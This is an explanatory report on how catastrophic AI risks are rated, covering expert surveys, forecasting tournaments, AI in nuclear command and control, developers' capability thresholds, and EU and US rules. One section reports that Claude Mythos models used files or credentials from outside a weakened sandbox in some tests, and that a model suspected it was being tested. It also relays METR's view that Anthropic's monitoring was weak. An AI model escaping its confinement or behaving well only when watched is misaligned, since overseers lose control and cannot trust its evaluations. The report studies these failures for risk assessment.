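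MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, argues that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established risk-management frameworks. The panel's figures summarise beliefs, whereas engineers who apply such frameworks to dams can draw on records of past failures. But even if the panel's estimates were ten times too high, the remaining chance of about 2 per cent in five years would still be much more than engineers accept for a large dam above a city.

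### Why the figures cannot be added

Eighteen risks with at least a 10 per cent chance each add up to at least 180 per cent, which is impossible for a probability. A more careful reader might treat them as independent and calculate the chance that at least one catastrophe happens:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

This is also wrong, because the categories overlap. Suppose a company rushes out a powerful model to beat a competitor, weak regulation lets it through, and a terrorist group uses it to start a pandemic. That one event could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

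The risks may also rise and fall together, since faster AI progress than expected would make many of them more likely at once. Taken at face value, the ratings imply that the chance of one or more catastrophes is at least 21.5 per cent, the highest figure for any single risk. They do not show how much higher it might be, and the researchers did not ask the panel for a combined estimate.

### The forecasting tournaments

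Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite figures of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but the tournaments' definition of catastrophe required about 800 million deaths rather than one million.

The two ends of that range match the median estimates of two groups in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median was 0.01 per cent among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and 0.35 per cent among specialists. The question covered every kind of AI catastrophe, so it was broader than the Delphi study's weapons category.

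The higher threshold could explain the gap if events become rarer quickly enough as they get deadlier. If an event 800 times as deadly is also 800 times as rare, the panel's 21 per cent falls to 0.026 per cent (21 ÷ 800), which is within the tournament's range. But in records of past wars, those a hundred times as deadly have been only about ten times as rare. At that rate, an event 800 times as deadly is about 28 times as rare, and the panel's figure falls only to 0.74 per cent, which is twice the specialists' estimate and 74 times the superforecasters'. Both calculations treat the 21 per cent as a chance of a million deaths, although some of it must refer to money or other harm, so the two sets of numbers may conflict much less than they seem to.

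Differing definitions cannot explain the disagreement within the tournament, because both groups answered the same question and the specialists' figure was 35 times as high as the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' good records are some reason to prefer their figure, but those records come from questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting human catastrophes. The tournament also took place before ChatGPT's release. When the institute later checked the shorter-term predictions, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress.

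Saeri and colleagues add that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. They cite a question on one platform, Metaculus, about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That death threshold is a thousandth of the one in the panel's question, so similar answers to the two questions only weakly support the panel's estimates.

### What national-security practitioners fear

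The panel split accidental launch across its categories, but another survey asked directly about nuclear systems. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people, conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026, in which 87 per cent of respondents work or have worked for the US government. Asked about AI threats in general, 72 per cent of respondents put misuse by adversaries among their top three.

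On nuclear weapons, respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey were more afraid of an accident. Mistaken or ambiguous warnings from AI were named as a top risk by 62 per cent, and the same share named automation bias under time pressure. Half found the integration of AI into NC3 concerning, while 21 per cent viewed it positively. Ninety-six per cent said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

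These answers match the chain from wrong output to harm, and the respondents are closer to the institutions than most of the Delphi panel. But the answers show only how many people worry about a danger. Even if 62 per cent of respondents fear a false warning, the chance of one could still be very small.

Survey respondents did estimate the probability of a catastrophe from AI in general, defined as at least 10 million deaths by 2050. Forty per cent of them put it at 5 per cent or more, and a quarter at 10 per cent or more. Most gave less than 5 per cent, even though their estimates covered a period about five times as long as the Delphi panel's.

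Among respondents who said how much risk they would accept, 61 per cent put the actual risk "at or above" their own limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues later write that most respondents think the risk already exceeds their limit. This overstates the result because the 61 per cent includes people who think the risk is exactly at their limit. Another question asked about AI escaping human control within ten years. The median estimate of the probability was 33 per cent, and the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. The institute's online summary mistakes this median for a share of respondents, stating that 33 per cent "expected that scenario to occur".

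The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funded the survey. In the foreword, Philip Reiner and Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, write that they chose the sample size to avoid bias in either direction. A larger sample makes an average more stable, but it does not correct for bias in who accepts the invitation.

### Ratings in words

Other assessments give no probabilities. CNAS judged in 2024 that AI had not yet significantly changed catastrophic risk in any single domain. This does not contradict the Delphi panel, which was predicting harm up to 2030. CNAS's judgment also concerns only how much AI had changed the risk, so the risk of nuclear war, for example, could be high even if AI had added nothing to it.

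In the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report on catastrophic risks, Garcia ranks AI integration into NC3 as the most serious long-term military risk but does not estimate how likely a disaster is. The ranking addresses nuclear accidents more directly than anything in the Delphi study, but it is based on one author's reasoning, without a panel to measure how widely others agree.

RAND's 2024 assessment for the US government covered six threats, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. It treated AI largely as something that could make the others worse. On that view, a separate risk estimate for AI is somewhat artificial, because a nuclear war that began when an AI system misread a radar signal would count as both an AI catastrophe and a nuclear one.

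The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI but does not estimate the overall chance of catastrophe. It groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose measures that do not work if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for proof of a danger.

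Such groupings affect which dangers get rated. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one scheme in which the routes to catastrophe are misalignment, a single point of failure, and overreliance. Another scheme uses societal harms, misuse, and loss of control. A case where an officer believes a false warning fits easily under overreliance in the first scheme but has no obvious place in the second.

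| Assessment | Date of judgment | What it rated | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | AI killing about 800 million people by 2030 | Probability, median | 0.01% (superforecasters), 0.35% (specialists) |
| CNAS | June 2024 | AI's effect so far on catastrophic risk in each domain | Words | No significant change yet, at least no obvious one |
| RAND | 2024 | Six global threats, including AI | Mostly words | AI could worsen other threats |
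| Saeri and colleagues | September to November 2025 | Deliberate use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks, to 2030 | Severity from 1 to 5, and probability | 3.49; 21.0% chance of catastrophe, or 12% with pragmatic measures |
| Garcia | 2025 | Long-term risks of military AI | Ranking in words | Integration into NC3 is the most serious |
| International AI Safety Report | 2026 | Evidence on risks from general-purpose AI | Words | No overall probability |
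| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | April to July 2026 | AI killing at least 10 million people by 2050 | Share of respondents | 40% put the chance at 5% or more |

The sources in the table are not fully independent. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the practitioner survey, and Janet Egan, who co-wrote the later CNAS report on AI and national security, are both contributing authors on the Delphi study, and many of its contributing authors served on its panel. Two people could change the average of the 84 ratings for weapons and cyberattacks only slightly, but experts in this field also read the same papers and attend the same meetings. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views separately.

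## How particular uses and models are graded

A survey that gives one rating to all deliberate use of AI in weapons does little to help an official decide whether a single program may merge radar and satellite data. Other grades are narrower. Nuclear specialists have graded functions such as early warning, AI companies grade their own models, and lawmakers sort uses into classes with different duties.

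### Five nuclear uses compared

*Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, compared five ways of using AI in nuclear forces. Jill Hruby had run Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The study's chart plots each use by benefit and risk, with colours marking its likely effect on strategic stability, which is high when states have no reason to strike first or to build more weapons.

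| Use | Benefit | Risk | Effect on stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable communication: cyber defence, finding working routes for messages | The greatest in NC3 | The lowest in NC3 | Probably stabilising |
| Decision support: describing the situation, suggesting responses | Real | Manageable, but needs close attention | Probably stabilising if done carefully |
| Early warning: detecting launches, spotting preparations, describing an attack | Real | Wrong information, because training data are sparse | Depends on the sensors |
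| Fully autonomous nuclear weapons | Some, such as evading defences | High | Destabilising |
| Automated retaliatory launch | Might deter an attack | The highest in NC3 | The most destabilising in NC3 |

Hruby and Miller reasoned from how AI and nuclear forces work rather than calculating scores. Most of the uses were hypothetical when they published the study in August 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

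Hruby and Miller grade decision support somewhat inconsistently. In the summary, they group it with communication as relatively low in risk, but in the final comparison they group it with early warning as something to consider closely. The grade also covers two different jobs, describing what is happening and suggesting responses. They see clear value in software for the first but doubt that the second requires AI. They also warn that a wrong analysis could pass from a conventional military system into the nuclear one.

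Early warning has a single position on the chart, though it covers even more varied uses. Using AI with today's satellites and radars would probably be stabilising if engineers managed the risks, because it could leave leaders more of the roughly 15 minutes they have to decide during an attack by land-based missiles. New sensors that track hypersonic missiles would reassure the United States, but Russia would worry that the same data could guide interceptors. Software that spots mobile launchers preparing to fire could push a country with few missiles to launch them on warning.

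Hruby and Miller wanted governments to avoid automated launch and to ban fully autonomous nuclear weapons until the technology is better understood. They also suggested requiring decision-support software to offer non-nuclear responses alongside nuclear ones. That would partly address the danger that a model omits restrained options, although the software could comply by offering one weak non-nuclear response.

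### Disagreement about early warning

Other specialists have graded the same functions differently. At a February 2025 workshop, 30 people from government, research and funding bodies put maintenance and early warning among the low-stakes uses and planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier ones, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists operational planning and predictive maintenance as areas where AI could make nuclear forces more efficient.

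The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, published a few months after the workshop, treats both early warning and decision support as high-stakes.

Much of this disagreement comes from people using "AI" to mean different things. The workshop's low risk grade for early warning referred to older software that merges data by fixed rules, which participants said the United States already uses. Engineers can test such rules one by one, although the software fails in situations that no rule covers. The concern in the memo is more about generative models, which can invent facts. Workshop participants also saw more risk in communications and intelligence work when they considered generative AI.

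What an AI system is used for matters as well as the technology. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions but wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how conflicts escalate. People have time to challenge a bad answer in a study, though the models' unstable advice in simulated crises would still be a problem.

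### A threshold for integration

In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a report for the European Leadership Network, Saltini (2023) argued that risk depends on the model, its function and the amount of human supervision. An opaque model does less harm when it routes messages than when it advises a leader. She proposed scoring models by these factors and declaring a moratorium on putting high-risk ones into nuclear command.

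The report drew partly on two exercises with experts from the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. Many participants went back to traditional systems under pressure, while younger participants were more willing to trust AI. Participants also stressed the value of separate warning systems that don't all rely on the same AI data.

Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, later proposed that a failure of AI should never have catastrophic consequences. To judge whether a system meets this threshold, an assessor looks at the technology, the AI's role in or near nuclear command, and the human control and backup around it.

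A good use to test is a hypothetical warning centre that merges its data with a neural network. Hruby and Miller cite reports that NORAD, the American and Canadian command that checks missile warnings, was working on a system called Pathfinder to combine military, commercial and government sensor data.

The assessor starts with the technology. The program does badly on this variable because it is opaque, it depends partly on simulated data, and an attacker could deceive it.

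An AI system that only produces a picture of a possible attack has a more limited role than an automated launch system. But the people who decide whether to wake the president receive that picture, so a mistake could have grave effects within minutes.

Human control depends on how the centre uses the program. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress that he favoured having a human on the loop for missile detection, to benefit from the machine's speed. A centre could instead require officers to confirm each warning on separate displays. The assessor then considers what would happen if the program failed. The table applies Saltini's threshold to three invented designs.

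| Design | The program reports an attack that isn't happening | The program misses a real attack | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merged picture replaces the separate displays | Officers cannot see that the radar has detected nothing | The screen stays calm although the radar has detected missiles | Fails |
| The merged picture is an extra, and officers must confirm warnings on the separate displays | Officers find that the radar has detected nothing | The separate displays still show the missiles | Probably passes |
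| As above, but the program may alert leaders before the radar can confirm | Leaders start deciding on the basis of a false warning | The separate displays still show the missiles | Fails |

Hruby and Miller discuss a design close to the third. If satellites had already detected preparations at a launch site, an early alert would give leaders the most time, and officers could correct it later. The alert would come earlier because it would skip the check that makes the second design acceptable.

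The second design passes only if officers have time to use both displays. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The same program could therefore pass in the United States but fail in Pakistan.

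### Measuring the chance of an accident

Taken literally, a rule that failure must never lead to catastrophe would exclude almost any warning system, including existing ones. Another article in War on the Rocks proposes that engineers estimate the chance of an accidental launch for a particular combination of AI and other equipment, and that governments keep that chance below an agreed threshold. The idea comes from the regulation of civil nuclear power.

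The difficulty is proving that a system meets the limit. If it has a probability p of failing in each independent trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who want 95 per cent confidence set that chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show that a program raises a false alarm on fewer than one day in a million, testers would need about 3 million simulated days, or more than 8,000 simulated years, without one. A computer could run these quickly, but the result would hold only if the simulated days resembled real ones. Reactor engineers can estimate the risk of an accident from long records of how often pumps and valves fail, but no comparable record exists of how presidents respond to a warning from an AI system.

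A probability limit would still help engineers compare designs. They might not know whether the annual chance of an accident is one in 10,000 or one in a million, but they could show that removing an independent display raises it.

### What governments agree on

In their October 2025 report for SIPRI, Su and colleagues found that nuclear-armed and other states broadly accept that AI in nuclear systems brings risks. The states also share a principle of human control, but it does not specify which actions people must perform themselves. An assessor therefore cannot use the principle to choose among the three designs above, because a person makes the final decision in all of them.

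Officials from some countries without nuclear weapons feared that a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would make a human decision to use them look legitimate. The United States wanted those countries to support its 2023 declaration on military AI, so it left the pledge out of the revised version.

Su and colleagues suggest starting with a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, because no country is thought to operate one yet. They also want regulators to apply stricter standards to riskier AI, including in secret programmes, much as European law does for civilian uses. In 2026 the Arms Control Association proposed technical talks on automated "firebreaks", and the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* project aims to produce a list of specific safety measures to choose from.

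### The proposed American tests

The United States had no agreed way to assess AI in nuclear command at the time of the February 2025 workshop. The memo from the Federation of American Scientists recommends a standard framework with three kinds of test:

- Engineers would measure how often a model invents facts, using data close to what it would see in service, some of which would be secret.
- Operators would work with the system while tired, distracted or under pressure, so that testers could look for automation bias.
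- Specialists would attack the system with known methods, such as corrupted training data or hidden instructions, and watch how both the software and its users respond.

Several bodies would write the framework, including Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply it. The memo rates AI that models how warheads age as less risky than AI used in early warning, though a leak could reveal weapon designs.

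The test with tired operators is the most valuable of the three, because most experiments on automation bias have used civilians or students in artificial tasks. The framework's main weakness is that it has no pass mark. Strategic Command would also be assessing tools that it wants to use, so an outside reviewer would need the power to reject them.

Testing a tool by itself also doesn't compare it with the alternatives. Workshop participants pointed out that leaders could gain time to decide in other ways, some less risky than AI. The Federation of American Scientists therefore recommends comparing each proposal with changes in doctrine, organisation or simpler technology. A program might pass every test and still be a poor choice if a change in launch plans would give the president more time.

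New methods may also be needed because AI differs from older nuclear technology. Participants in a later discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) often compared AI with nuclear weapons but concluded that AI needs its own frameworks for managing risk.

### Developers' capability thresholds

AI companies grade what a model can do, usually before they know where customers will deploy it. The definitions below come from the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

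| Developer and level | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, threshold for stronger safeguards | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | No formal threshold, but a subject for further study |
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Removes obstacles to attacking on a large scale |
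| OpenAI, Critical | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process itself | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Helps with major attacks enough to add severe expected harm |

The companies use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, whereas the laboratory trial of novices compared it with the internet of 2025. Google's definition depends on expected harm, so applying it requires estimating the number of attackers as well as testing the model. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

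A model can receive a high grade even when tests have not shown that it has the ability in question. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the biological threshold. This precaution is sensible when trials are slow and models improve quickly, but it means the grade partly reflects the company's uncertainty.

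In late 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for hacking, the top level in its framework. The grade describes what the models can do without the safeguards that limit public users. Under the framework's 2025 text, OpenAI would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The decision to release these models therefore depended on a second judgment about how well the safeguards work.

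### Anthropic's low rating and METR's review

Anthropic also rates the chance that its models will act against people's wishes when the stakes are high. In November 2026 it rated this risk as low for Claude Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security reported that month in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

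The new model also suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test could score as highly as one that always behaves well.

A month earlier, the evaluation group METR had examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July (*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, October 2026). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

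METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR believed the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A low risk rating may still hold for a more capable model if it rests on strong safeguards, but if it rests on limited ability, each new model weakens the case for it. METR's agreement applied to the situation in July, so it does not confirm the rating for Mythos 5.2.

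OpenAI's grade of Critical and Anthropic's grade of low measure different risks, so a single model could deserve both. OpenAI's grade covers what a person could do with the model, while Anthropic's covers what the model might do against its operators' wishes.

Neither grade would be enough to decide whether a warning centre should install the model. GPT-6.2 Astra could look for flaws in a copy of the centre's network without handling any warnings. A small neural network that a contractor trained to read radar signals could raise a false alarm, even though it would fall far below any threshold for hacking or biology. It might not be graded at all, because developers' frameworks concentrate on their most capable general models.

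### What the law leaves out

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) grades many systems by their use. Its high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and allow effective human oversight, and the law mentions automation bias explicitly. These duties were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

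The act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, or to systems made solely for scientific research. Under its explanatory text, components used only for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. Software that balances a power grid may therefore be high-risk even though the security program that can disconnect the grid's computers is not.

The act also has a separate class for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The amount of computation is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, since a much smaller model trained on biological data might be more useful for designing a pathogen.

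Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, classifies AI used by US civilian agencies as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems, assess their effects and train the people who supervise them, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements. The memorandum does not bind private companies or apply to national security systems.

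| Use of AI | EU high-risk rules | US high-impact rules |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing an electricity grid | Apply | Apply only if a federal agency uses it |
| Isolating infected computers at the same utility | Do not apply if cybersecurity is its only purpose | Apply only if a federal agency uses it and safety depends on it |
| Designing proteins with a tool made solely for research | Do not apply | May apply to a federal agency's work with dangerous agents |
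| Recommending military targets | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| Merging missile-warning data | Do not apply | Do not apply |

Other American rules cover parts of the last two rows. Directive 3000.09 sets reviews for autonomous weapons, but that category is usually read to exclude programs that only recommend targets or merge warnings. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 bars suppliers from disabling military AI, a rule that concerns who controls the software rather than how often it is wrong.

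Congress came closest to addressing AI in nuclear warning in section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this statement of policy says AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. Like the Lima statement, it does not cover AI's role in supplying the information used to make those decisions.
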